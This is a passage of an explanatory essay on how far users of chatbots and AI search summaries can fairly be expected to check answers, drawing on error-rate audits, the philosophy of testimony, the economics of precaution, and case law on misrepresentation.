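# How much checking can fairly be demanded of people who rely on AI answers

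## What users are asked to check, and why AI answers need checking

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's AI search summaries and the assistants on business websites all answer questions in finished prose. People act on those answers when they treat an illness, book a journey or fill in a form. Some of the answers are wrong, and the companies that supply them commonly attach a notice saying they may be, often with advice to check. Lawyers, economists and designers disagree about how much checking users can fairly be expected to do, and how much is the responsibility of the companies and professionals who give them the answers.

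In the spring of 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected several thousand of Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). One summary included the claim that "Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". The mission had a crew but did not orbit the Moon. According to a page Google had linked as a source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

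To check (or verify) a claim here means to compare it with evidence that does not come from the same AI answer, as a reader does by opening that page and comparing it with the summary. Reliance covers both acting on a claim and believing it for the purpose of acting, so a pupil who copies the sentence into her homework relies on it. Because the claim is wrong, this is overreliance. Google is the provider, the company that makes the AI system and offers it. A science museum that put a chatbot on its own website would be a deployer. The checking cost is the time, money and skill that one check takes. Here it is a click and a minute's reading, provided the pupil suspects that "orbits" is the word to look up, though nothing in the sentence sets that word apart.

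Some answers can have higher stakes and be harder to check. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put health questions to Google, including one from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. A parent who opened them all would find the advice neither confirmed nor denied, and would have to look elsewhere.

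### How a fluent answer goes wrong

A language model, the software behind these tools, writes a small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is after the words so far. It learns the probabilities from an enormous body of text, which contains many sentences about films' release dates but perhaps only a handful that give the date of one particular film. So the model learns the form of the statement far more reliably than the fact. When it has not learned the date, it will often supply a plausible one, in the same confident style that it uses for dates it has learned. Further training can make this more or less common. If a developer rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", the model learns to guess, as students do when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers.

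Missing knowledge is only one cause of wrong answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, tested 18 leading models on questions that most people find easy. About 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepting a false premise, when a detail in the question had changed. Some smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. The models' tone was a poor guide to these errors. Anthropic's models voiced doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label the correct responses, so the data can't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

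Tools that search the web add a step meant to prevent such errors. A search engine fetches pages, the model writes its answer with their text in front of it, and the system attaches links. The links show that the pages exist. Whether the pages contain the claim is another matter, and it can fail in several ways:

- The model loses a distinction as it condenses, which is how a loop around the Moon became an orbit.
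- It carries a detail over from the wrong page. One summary gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars that its sources reported only for the 2025 ceremony.
- It picks one side where its sources conflict, as with a film that one cited page dated to 2023 and another to 2024.
- It adds something that no cited page mentions, perhaps remembered from training. A summary named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that appeared in none of its sources.

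Agnoli and colleagues raise the possibility that the system writes its answer first and then searches for matching pages, in which case the links would not be the evidence the answer is based on. Their data cannot show whether this happens, but summaries without citations scored about as well on physicians' marking criteria as summaries with them.

### How often answers are wrong

AI answers have no single error rate, because the rate depends on the questions, whether the model is allowed to search, and what the testers count as an error.

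The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives each model 3,000 open-ended factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test and allows no web search, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

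Suppose two models each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly, close to the test's best score of 68. The model with a rate of 59% would answer about 21 of the other 35 wrongly, and the one with a rate of 11% about 4. If partial answers are left out, about one in four definite answers from the first model, which guesses freely, would be wrong, compared with about one in eighteen from the second, more cautious model.

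Everyday questions are easier than these. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed the questions that had become too easy, and most assistants can now search. The rates also change quickly, so a user's experience with one version is a poor guide to how far to trust the next. In September, on the older set of questions, the firm recorded a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

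Kelly and colleagues measured whether a model that can do a task does it every time. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants, many of them about pictures, and ran each question six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would succeed on all sixteen tries if it attempted each variant in a group four times. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The single-try figure is relevant to someone who asks once, and the stricter one to someone who gives the tool the same kind of job week after week. Neither figure estimates the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had already failed. People working with pen and paper also made mistakes, scoring 90.8% on a comparable sample.

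Xu and colleagues ran the broadest 2026 audit of search summaries. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April, broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims, and used a language model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with one another on the rest of the unsupported claims. The audit measured faithfulness to sources, which doesn't establish whether a claim is true. The 11.0% figure could be too high because the audit left out the text of social media pages. If every claim marked unsupported in summaries that cite such pages were in fact supported, the share would drop to about 5.3%. The figure could also be too low, since the audit counted the Oscars end time as supported.

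Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result in September, with 3,611 health questions. Only about half of the statements in the summaries could be compared with a cited page, and the page supported an estimated 56.7% of those (margin of error 45% to 69%). A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found health among the best-supported topics, at about 95%. The difference is probably due mostly to the questions. The 74 health summaries in the spring audit came from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions of the kind people put to a chatbot, and the share of supported statements fell as the questions grew more complex. Their checking software was also stricter than their human coders. Someone who describes a health problem in detail should probably expect a level of support nearer the lower figure.

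The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches with known answers. Google's summaries were right 85% of the time in the autumn of 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after a change of model. But they also became harder to check, because the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% under the older model. Google objected that the study had "serious holes", and the study did not compare the summaries with ordinary search results.

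### Who can check, and how

Four parties can catch an error in an AI answer. The provider can test a system before release, see mistakes that recur across millions of conversations and correct them once for everybody, but it does not know what any one person will do with an answer. A deployer, such as an airline or a tax office, knows its own rules and can compare its assistant's answers with them. A professional who uses AI for a client, such as a lawyer or physician, has the training to notice what a layperson would miss. Only the user knows her circumstances and what depends on the answer, but she often asks the AI because she lacks the knowledge to judge its answer.

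Her easiest check is to open the cited source, which shows what the page contains but not whether it is right. Checking one page is quick, but the median summary in the spring audit had 12 claims and 8 links, so fully checking one short answer takes real work. Some summaries also give her no source to open. Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 17.6% of summaries on high-risk health questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones, though the contrast was weaker for short questions.

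When the cited page doesn't address a claim, a user needs an independent source and enough skill to tell a good one from a bad one. Asking an expert takes more effort, but it can reveal what the answer left out. Comparing claims with sources won't reveal a missing warning, for example. Of the points that the health summaries lost on accuracy under physicians' criteria, 89% were for missing content and 11% for false statements.

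Asking the AI again takes almost no effort, but it is not an independent check. About half of the shortfall in consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions on which its answers varied. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but a repeated one is weak evidence that the answer is right. Asking another company's model is only a limited check, because models can fail on the same questions. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle. Asking the AI for a source and then reading it is a check, because the evidence comes from outside the AI.

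### What the notices and terms ask for

Google prints a line under its search summaries warning that AI responses may include mistakes. This general notice is not tied to any particular claim and gives the reader nothing specific to do. OpenAI has asked more of its users. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's message box told them to check important information, which left them to decide what was important. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate answers for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate, and told them not to treat the answers as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Read literally, the terms required users to check a film's release date as well as a drug's dose.

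None of these texts helps a user find the doubtful word in a sentence about the Moon. Claim marking, a design that points to the claims most in need of a check, is meant to do that. Judges decide whether a general notice protects a company in court, but it would take experiments to show whether the notice changes what people do.

### Three senses of "demand"

Saying that users should check AI answers can mean three things. In law, it usually means that a person who did not check may lose all or part of a claim for compensation. Courts seldom order people to check. They decide afterwards who bears the loss, often by asking whether the reliance was reasonable, meaning that a careful person in the same position might also have relied on the statement. Morally, it means that users can fairly be expected to check, given who profits from the answer, who knew of the risk and who could most easily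 have prevented the error. In practice, it means that users are able to check, given their time, their skill and the number of answers they read in a day.

The parent with the injured child shows how these senses can differ. She could open eight pages, so in the practical sense we can ask her to. It may still be unfair to ask, if Google could have withheld an instruction that none of its own sources contained. A court might excuse her for trusting the summary, or blame her for not phoning a doctor, without deciding what would have been fair. The practical sense limits the moral one, since it is hard to blame people for not doing what they could not have done. But it doesn't limit contracts in this way, so a company's terms can require users to evaluate every answer, whether or not any user could do so.

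## Moral and economic arguments about who should check

Philosophers have argued for centuries about when a person may believe something just because someone said it. Economists and legal scholars separately debate which of several people should take the trouble to prevent a loss. Both debates began before computers, so their arguments need some testing before anyone applies them to AI answers.

### Believing what we are told

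In philosophy, testimony is anything one person tells another, from a witness's statement in court to a friend's remark that he has bought a puppy. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs, besides the speaker's word, to be justified in believing it.

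Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought a listener has a presumptive right to believe what she is told, which she loses only when she has reason to think the statement false or unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Reid based this on human nature, since people tend to tell the truth and believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. The modern philosopher C. A. J. Coady added an argument against Hume. To show from experience that people usually speak truly about history or medicine, we would have to confirm an impossible number of facts in person, and if we asked others to confirm them, we would be relying on testimony again. Coady therefore counts testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*. Tyler Burge reached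 a similar position with his Acceptance Principle, a general right to accept what others present as true. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, traces this right to a human ability to learn from others that is reliable in normal conditions. Burge later gave up the bolder claim that beliefs gained this way can sometimes be justified independently of experience, but the principle does not depend on that claim.

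Hume's successors, among them Elizabeth Fricker, reply that this makes hearers gullible. If a reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger, believing it merely because she has no reason to doubt it seems careless. On this view she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Critics answer that the requirement is too strict, because three-year-olds learn from their parents without any such reasons, and a traveller may reasonably believe a stranger who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. Some philosophers take a middle position, on which the hearer needs only modest reasons, provided that the speaker really is reliable.

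None of these views requires a hearer to check every statement. On Reid's view, a user could believe an AI answer until something looked wrong. On Fricker's view, the user would first need grounds for trusting the source on that kind of question, but a good track record could be enough. Read most strictly, a company's terms require users to evaluate each answer, which is more than either side of the debate requires of people listening to one another.

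### Whether the right to believe extends to AI

In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), Burge argued that we can't properly treat a clock's output as an assertion, so our right to believe speakers doesn't cover it. We trust a clock because we have evidence that clocks keep time. He extended his account to computers a year later in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), which Graham lists among Burge's papers on learning from what others say. A chatbot falls awkwardly between a clock and a human speaker because it is a machine that produces sentences.

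Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) identifies three reasons why most theories of testimony exclude AI answers. A machine has no intention to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible for a falsehood, and it can disappoint people but not betray them. Some philosophers still allow that people can learn from such a source. Fricker calls a recorded train announcement "fake testimony", but thinks that a passenger who discovers it is a recording still has her basis for believing it. One likely reason is that a railway company is responsible for the announcement. Sanford Goldberg says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. His examples leave open how to divide the blame between programmer and user.

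*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), though mainly about what AI systems say of their inner states, points out that people already treat AI statements about facts as an informant's word and not as a thermometer reading. This habit explains why users extend the presumption of trust to chatbots, but it doesn't justify them. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer like a person's. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, objects that inventing or revising concepts in this way does little to solve the important questions. The objection is fair as far as checking goes, because a user can't tell from the new label when to believe a statement.

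Reid's own grounds for trusting testimony apply poorly to AI. A language model has no natural disposition to tell the truth, and a hearer's sense of when a speaker is being dishonest is little help when right and wrong answers come in the same tone. Reliability in normal conditions, the ground that Graham finds in Burge, could in principle hold for an AI system. Whether it does has to be measured, and error rates vary widely across systems and kinds of question.

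If the presumption does extend to some AI answers, a general notice that they may be wrong doesn't cancel it by itself. The notice gives the user a real reason for doubt only if she also knows that errors are common on questions like hers. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* defends a duty to recheck in a different kind of case. In its example, Andrea has worked out that a bill comes to $45 and then receives evidence that she may have gone wrong, so she ought to work it out again. Her evidence concerns one particular calculation, whereas a general notice appears under correct and incorrect answers alike. People who know that their friends sometimes get things wrong don't lose the right to believe them.

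### Whether users have grounds for trust

On Fricker's view the user must be able to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through five ways in which people ordinarily do this online and finds that chatbots frustrate them all:

- Authority fails because a chatbot has no standing as an expert and, in his view, no concern for truth.
- Style fails because a model can write like a physicist whether or not the physics is right. Among people, fluency in a subject usually comes with some knowledge of it.
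- Plausible content helps only in one direction. A reader can throw out an absurd claim, but a plausible one may be a guess in the form of an assertion.
- Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then go flatly wrong about an obscure thesis related to it.
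- Sampling means comparing several sources. Several chatbots are little better than one, and someone who consults traditional sources as well might ask why she needed the chatbot.

Magnus also thinks a single error rate would not help, since the rate varies so much between questions and versions. Some of his case is dated, because his examples come from a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up, and an assistant that searches the web can lead its user to a real authority. His point about calibration has held up better. A tool that handles familiar questions well can still fail on the next one, and a user who needs to ask that question can't judge the answer.

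Another philosopher, Adam Carter, is more optimistic, and thinks that users can filter what a chatbot tells them. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, shows how much this could achieve. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the user judges any given claim correctly with probability b, believing the claims that she judges true and ignoring the others. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

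ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, 93% of the answers she accepts are true. If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, that figure is only 60%. Iizuka does not claim that real users filter well, and notes that they may miss signs of an AI error if they unconsciously treat the machine as a person.

The formula is symmetrical, so an AI that is right 90% of the time, with a user who judges correctly only 60% of the time, also produces beliefs that are 93% true. This bears on who should make the effort, because a provider that raises its AI's accuracy from 60% to 90% benefits all its users, while each user has to acquire her own skill in each subject.

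In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that even a high rate of correct answers would not entitle a user to trust the AI alone. He distinguishes reliability from safety. A parachute that opens on 99% of jumps is reliable, but it is not safe if a design flaw means that it nearly fails every time. Pritchard holds that knowledge requires safety. Someone who concludes from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a respected newspaper. He classes generative AI with the flawed parachute because it is designed to give suitable-looking answers, and so can easily and unpredictably give false ones. He allows that a user who is alert to errors and has independent support can still gain knowledge with its help.

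The argument gives users a reason to check, but it may apply too broadly. Pritchard treats generative AI as one source, but how easily it goes wrong depends on the question. If a model correctly names a famous president however the question is worded, it is hard to see how that answer could easily have been false. People also often act sensibly without knowledge in his sense, as when they take an umbrella because of a doubtful forecast. His newspaper example also suggests that providers could make users' beliefs safe by taking care themselves. The reader of the lottery results checks nothing, and her belief is safe because the newspaper took care before it printed them.

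### Experts, and when to stop

People cannot assess much of what they ask an AI about. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic account of this situation. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has not collected the evidence for either, and says he may lack the mathematical ability ever to obtain it for relativity. He points out that life is too short to collect all the relevant evidence. He concludes that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it, and that it is sometimes irrational for her to think for herself. For example, he argues that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and diagnose herself, since her judgement would be worse than even the less competent doctor's.

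Hardwig's defence of deference requires a chain of authority to end with somebody who has done the inquiry and holds the evidence, and AI answers often fail to meet this condition. When a search summary accurately reports a page by a hospital's physicians, the chain is intact but one link longer. When the summary adds an instruction that no source contains, the user has nobody with the evidence to defer to. Users usually can't tell which has happened without opening the page.

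His argument also changes what a demand to check can mean. A user can check a film's release date against the evidence herself. But for an irregular heartbeat, the sensible check is to ask a physician, so telling a layperson to verify the answer means telling her to find and perhaps pay for a professional.

A user also needs to know when she has checked enough. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial, feels the burner, asks a neighbour to look and then worries whether the neighbour is trustworthy. Some double-checking is good practice, and surgeons who know which arm to amputate should still look at the chart. But Friedman argues that to check again is to reopen the question and suspend judgement on it, which is no longer justified once the evidence is good enough. Further checking is then a mistake, even if each check adds a little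 evidence and takes no time or effort. She gives no fixed number of checks, and allows that the stopping point may vary with the stakes.

Under this limit, a user who has confirmed a museum's opening hours on the museum's own page need not check further. The limit is a weaker defence for a user who has only asked the same chatbot twice, because Friedman suspects that repeating an identical test soon adds nothing.

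### What one check is worth

Friedman sets aside the practical burden of checking, but the standard economic test starts with it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless when B is less than P × L. Hand applied it to the barge's owner, who was seeking compensation, so from the beginning the formula measured the care an injured party should have taken.

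For AI answers the formula needs one more term, because a check can miss the error. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the user relies on the wrong claim, and c the checking cost. A user who doesn't check faces an average loss of p × L. A user who checks pays c for certain and still loses L when the claim is wrong and the check misses it, an average of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

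p × d × L > c.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each 2% likely to be wrong, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. A check catches 90% of errors and takes her three minutes, so its cost, c, is $1. If errors are independent, the answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Checking every claim would take an hour and cost $20, which is a lot of work for an answer that probably has no errors. Checking a single claim is worthwhile only if an error in it would cause a loss of more than $1 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about $56.

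The break-even figure moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Loss above which a check pays |
|---|---|
| None | $56 |
| 10% of claims are wrong | $11 |
| 0.2% of claims are wrong | $556 |
| The user catches only 30% of errors | $167 |
| The check is a $150 consultation with an expert | $8,333 |

If the 20 claims make up a travel plan, most are about restaurants and opening hours, where a mistake costs a few dollars, so she can leave those unchecked. A wrong visa rule might cost her $1,000, and checking that claim saves $18 on average for $1 of effort. So a user who knows only the stakes can cut an hour of checking to a few minutes, and marks on the claims most likely to be wrong would let her consider the chance of error too.

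The rule assumes that the user bears the loss, but a wrong claim in a report or a prescription can injure somebody else, whose loss should count too. It also values people's time and losses in dollars, which implies that someone on a low wage should check more because her time is worth less, although losing $56 hurts her more than it hurts a wealthy user. The rule is a reasonable guide to whether a check is worth making, but it doesn't settle who should make it or who should pay for the loss when nobody does.

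### The cheapest way to avoid the error

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", because that party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is worth the cost.

The provider should usually check for errors that many people will meet. Suppose a search summary contains a claim that is 2% likely to be wrong, and 100,000 people would each lose $40 by relying on an error in it. No reader should check, because a check is only worth a reader's time if the error would lose them at least $56. If they all checked anyway, they would spend $100,000 in time to save an average of $72,000. One equally good check by the provider, costing about $1, would save the same $72,000. The essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*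 makes the general point that one central change to a design spares every user from having to take constant care, which is an enormous burden in total.

The provider's advantage in checking shrinks when an answer has only one reader. If it employed people to check each private conversation, they would spend as much effort per claim as the user does, without knowing which claims the user meant to act on. The provider can still train its model to guess less, or withhold claims that the cited pages don't support, and those measures work across all conversations without anyone reading them.

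In other cases, somebody else is better placed to prevent harm. The Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that a securities firm using a generic AI model can reduce the legal risks more easily than the model's developer, partly because the firm has a compliance team. The same reasoning applies to an airline whose assistant misstates the airline's own refund rules. *Principles For Product Liability* assigns responsibility for deliberate misuse to the user, who can choose not to do it. Deliberate misuse, such as requesting a fake report, does not involve relying on a mistaken answer.

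The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining is free, the law's choice of who pays for harm doesn't affect efficiency. If a railway's sparks burn a farmer's crops, and the cheapest fix is for the farmer to plant clover, which is less likely to catch fire, a railway liable for fires would pay him to plant it. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses this example to explain why the choice of who pays matters when bargaining breaks down. AI users can't negotiate with OpenAI over the accuracy of one answer. They accept the standard terms or go without, and according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software makers disclaim all liability in those terms.

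It may also be pointless to hold the user liable if she won't check in response. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a theoretical model to compare making an AI's developer liable for the harm its errors cause with making its operator liable, such as a physician who uses it to diagnose patients. In the model, making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology improves. The model assumes two rational parties and uses no data on real behaviour. Still, if people rarely check regardless of the law, making them liable prevents few errors and only changes who bears the loss.

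### What fairness adds

An efficient division of checking can be unfair, and several moral arguments favour users whether or not it is efficient for them to check. The simplest concerns profit. Providers earn money from subscriptions and advertising because their answers save people time, partly by sparing them from looking things up. A provider that advertises this saving and then tells users to check everything keeps the income while users do the work it promised to save them. Users benefit too, though, often without paying. The argument is stronger against a business that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, since the business saves the wages while its customers take over catching mistakes.

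The argument about who knows the error rate favours users more clearly. Applying the checking rule requires some idea of p, and the table shows that the break-even loss is $11 at an error rate of 10% and $556 at 0.2%. A provider can measure its system on thousands of questions of a given kind, while a user sees a handful of answers and often never learns which were wrong. Even if the user should do the checking, it seems unfair to leave her to guess the error rate, and a notice that mistakes are possible doesn't include that rate.

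Some users can't check an AI's answers, or would have to spend so much time or money checking that the AI would be no use to them. People who ask an AI about a lease because they can't afford a lawyer find checking hardest and are least likely to spot an error themselves. Requiring everyone to verify important answers would come close to forbidding these people to rely on AI for such questions, while a lawyer with a legal database could comply easily. Telling them to study the subject is not a solution, for the reasons Hardwig gives. The most we can ask is that they seek help when the stakes are high and help is available.

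The last argument is that a tool loses its value if its output needs checking in full. A Munich court has used a version of this argument against a provider, and Magnus raises the same point by asking why one should consult the chatbot at all. The argument holds only for some uses, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who describes a half-remembered novel to a chatbot and gets a title back can confirm it in seconds, when searching for it might have taken an hour. For the 20-claim answer, full checking leaves a benefit if the user would have needed more than an hour to assemble the same claims herself. A summary is different because its purpose is to spare people from reading the sources, and a reader who must open every page to verify it has done the reading anyway. Providers who sell summaries and advice therefore can't consistently treat full checking as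 the user's normal job, while those who offer suggestions can more fairly expect it.

### The case for the user's responsibility

The best argument for making users check is that only they know L, the loss a wrong answer would cause. The same question about a drug dose may come from a novelist or from a parent with a sick child, and the provider often can't tell which. A release date may settle a bet or go into a contract. If the provider had to treat every answer as though a life depended on it, it would refuse many harmless questions and answer the rest more slowly. A user who is about to sign the contract can spend a dollar's worth of time looking up the one date that matters, and it is hard to see why anyone else should bear the loss if she doesn't.

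The user has also chosen the tool. She could have checked a museum's own website, for example, instead of asking a chatbot. She decides how to word the question, whether to mention circumstances that would change the answer, and when to act on it. If she passes the claim on as her own, she is responsible for what she tells others, as any speaker is. This argument is weaker when users have little choice. Google puts AI summaries above its search results whether or not users ask for them, and a customer who wants a refund may be able to reach only the company's chatbot.

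Price also matters, because many people use these tools free of charge, and a free answer can't sensibly come with the guarantees of a lawyer's $500 opinion. If providers had to compensate every user for every wrong answer, they would have to charge for that insurance, and people who ask about films would help to pay for those who stake their savings on a chatbot's advice. Full compensation would also leave careless users with no reason to take easy precautions. A low price justifies modest expectations, but it doesn't excuse a provider for an error that it knew about and could have corrected at little expense, just as being free doesn't excuse a newspaper for printing a poisonous recipe.

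## What the law has asked of people who rely on human statements

Judges have long had to decide who bears the loss when one person acts on another's false statement, which lawyers call a misrepresentation. In general the listener can sue if the statement was material and she lost something by relying on it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, summarises American judge-made law in books called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 538 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this listener would. For example, a seller's false claim that a house has no mortgage is material, but a wrong guess at the age of its front door usually isn't.

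A listener's remedy for relying on a false statement depends on why it was false. If the speaker lied, the listener can claim damages for fraud, also called deceit. If he was careless, she can claim damages for negligence, but only if he owed her a duty of care. If he was honest and careful, she usually gets no damages, though she may be able to cancel a contract that the statement led her to sign with him.

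A court considers the conduct of the person who relied on a statement when it decides whether she was entitled to rely on it. If she was, the speaker may still argue that she was careless of her own interests. This argument, called contributory negligence, can reduce or defeat her claim.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, separated fraud from carelessness in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to run steam trams. They believed this, but the right depended on official consent, which the authorities later refused for most of the route. An investor sued the directors for fraud and lost, because an honest mistake is not fraud, however careless. A speaker who doesn't care whether his statement is true has no honest belief in it, so courts treat his false statement as fraud.

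### Victims of fraud

In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor was selling a house and a share in his practice. He told the buyer, Mr Hurd, that the practice earned about £300 a year, showed him summaries that came to £200, and said other papers in the office showed the rest. Hurd could have read those papers, which showed almost no business, but he didn't. When he learned the truth just before completion, he refused to buy, and the solicitor sued.

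The trial judge thought that a buyer who passed up the chance to check could not claim to have relied on the seller's word. The Court of Appeal disagreed and cancelled the contract. Sir George Jessel, its senior judge, reasoned that someone who obtains a contract by a false statement can't excuse himself by saying that the other side should have discovered it was false. Hurd, the buyer, got no damages for fraud because he had not alleged that the seller, a solicitor, knew the figures were false, but he could still get out of the contract without proving a lie.

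American law is similarly lenient towards victims of fraud. Section 540 of the Restatement protects a listener who could have discovered the lie by investigating. Its example is a buyer who believes a seller's assurance that land carries no mortgage, although the register that would disprove it is in the courthouse across the street. Under Section 541, however, a listener can't recover if she knew that the statement was false or if this was obvious to her. Someone who is told that a horse is sound, and buys it after seeing that it has only one eye, has no claim. But a first-time buyer who doesn't recognize a subtler defect keeps her claim, even if any experienced rider would spot it. A red flag is a sign that would alert the person to a likely error without any investigation, so whether a defect is a red flag depends on what the buyer knows.

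The U.S. Supreme Court's *Field v. Mans* (1995) arose from a land sale. William and Norinne Field had sold land for $462,500 to a company controlled by Philip Mans, who personally guaranteed $187,500 of the price. If the company transferred the land without their consent, the whole remaining debt fell due at once. In October 1987 the company secretly transferred it. The next day Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive their rights, without mentioning the transfer. He went bankrupt three years later, and the Fields argued that bankruptcy should not wipe out a debt connected with fraud. The bankruptcy judge agreed that Mans had deceived them but ruled against them. He thought a prudent person would have checked whether the land had changed hands, and Mr Field's boss had even told him in 1988 that somebody else was claiming to own it.

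The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to require reasonable reliance, which holds everyone to the standard of a careful person. For this kind of fraud the law requires only justifiable reliance, which depends on the particular victim's knowledge and circumstances and includes no general duty to investigate. By the Court's count, 46 states had set a reliance standard for fraud by 1978. Of these, 36 used justifiable reliance or something close to it, five required reasonable reliance, and five required only that the victim had in fact relied.

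A claim can still fail under the lenient test. A person who discovers something that should serve as a warning has to look into it, and the remark by Mr Field's boss might have been such a warning. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to apply the right test. It pointed out that the more unreasonable the supposed reliance, the harder it is to believe that the victim relied at all. Because the test depends on the person's own knowledge, an expert has less protection than a novice.

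Listeners who help cause a false statement also get less protection. The bankruptcy statute requires a creditor's reliance to be reasonable when the falsehood is a written statement of the debtor's finances. The Supreme Court traced this requirement partly to the practices of consumer lenders. Some gave applicants a form with too little room for all their debts, told them to list only a few, and had them write that they had no others. If the borrower later went bankrupt, the lender used the false form to keep its debt from being discharged.

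The distinction between the two tests has since become less dependable, so an American who believes a lie can't count on the treatment that section 540 seems to promise. Gergen (2018), in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, argues that courts came to read justifiable reliance as reasonable reliance, an unintended result of a mid-century change that loosened the rules on what a speaker must have intended. Under that reading, judges can dismiss a fraud claim before hearing any evidence because the reliance looks unreasonable to them. Most claims against lower-ranked law schools for publishing misleading employment statistics ended this way.

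### People who rely on a careless speaker

English courts once rarely awarded damages for careless words that caused only financial loss, unless the speaker had a contract with the listener. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a speaker can owe a duty of care without a contract. An advertising agency had asked whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on it and lost money. Lord Reid said that someone who knows another person is trusting his skill can decline to answer, answer with a clear warning that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case he has accepted some responsibility for taking care. The bank had given such a warning, so it was not liable.

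Judges have limited who can sue over careless statements, because one statement can reach a great many people. In a 1951 dissent that the House of Lords later approved, Lord Denning wrote that accountants owe care to an investor to whom they show a company's accounts for a particular investment, but not to strangers who come across them. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Under section 552 of the Restatement, people who supply information in the course of business to guide others in their business transactions likewise owe care only to the person or limited group they mean to inform. A search summary that millions of people can read fits this rule badly. So does a parent's question about an injured child, which isn't a business transaction, though a separate section, 311, covers careless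 information that leads to physical harm.

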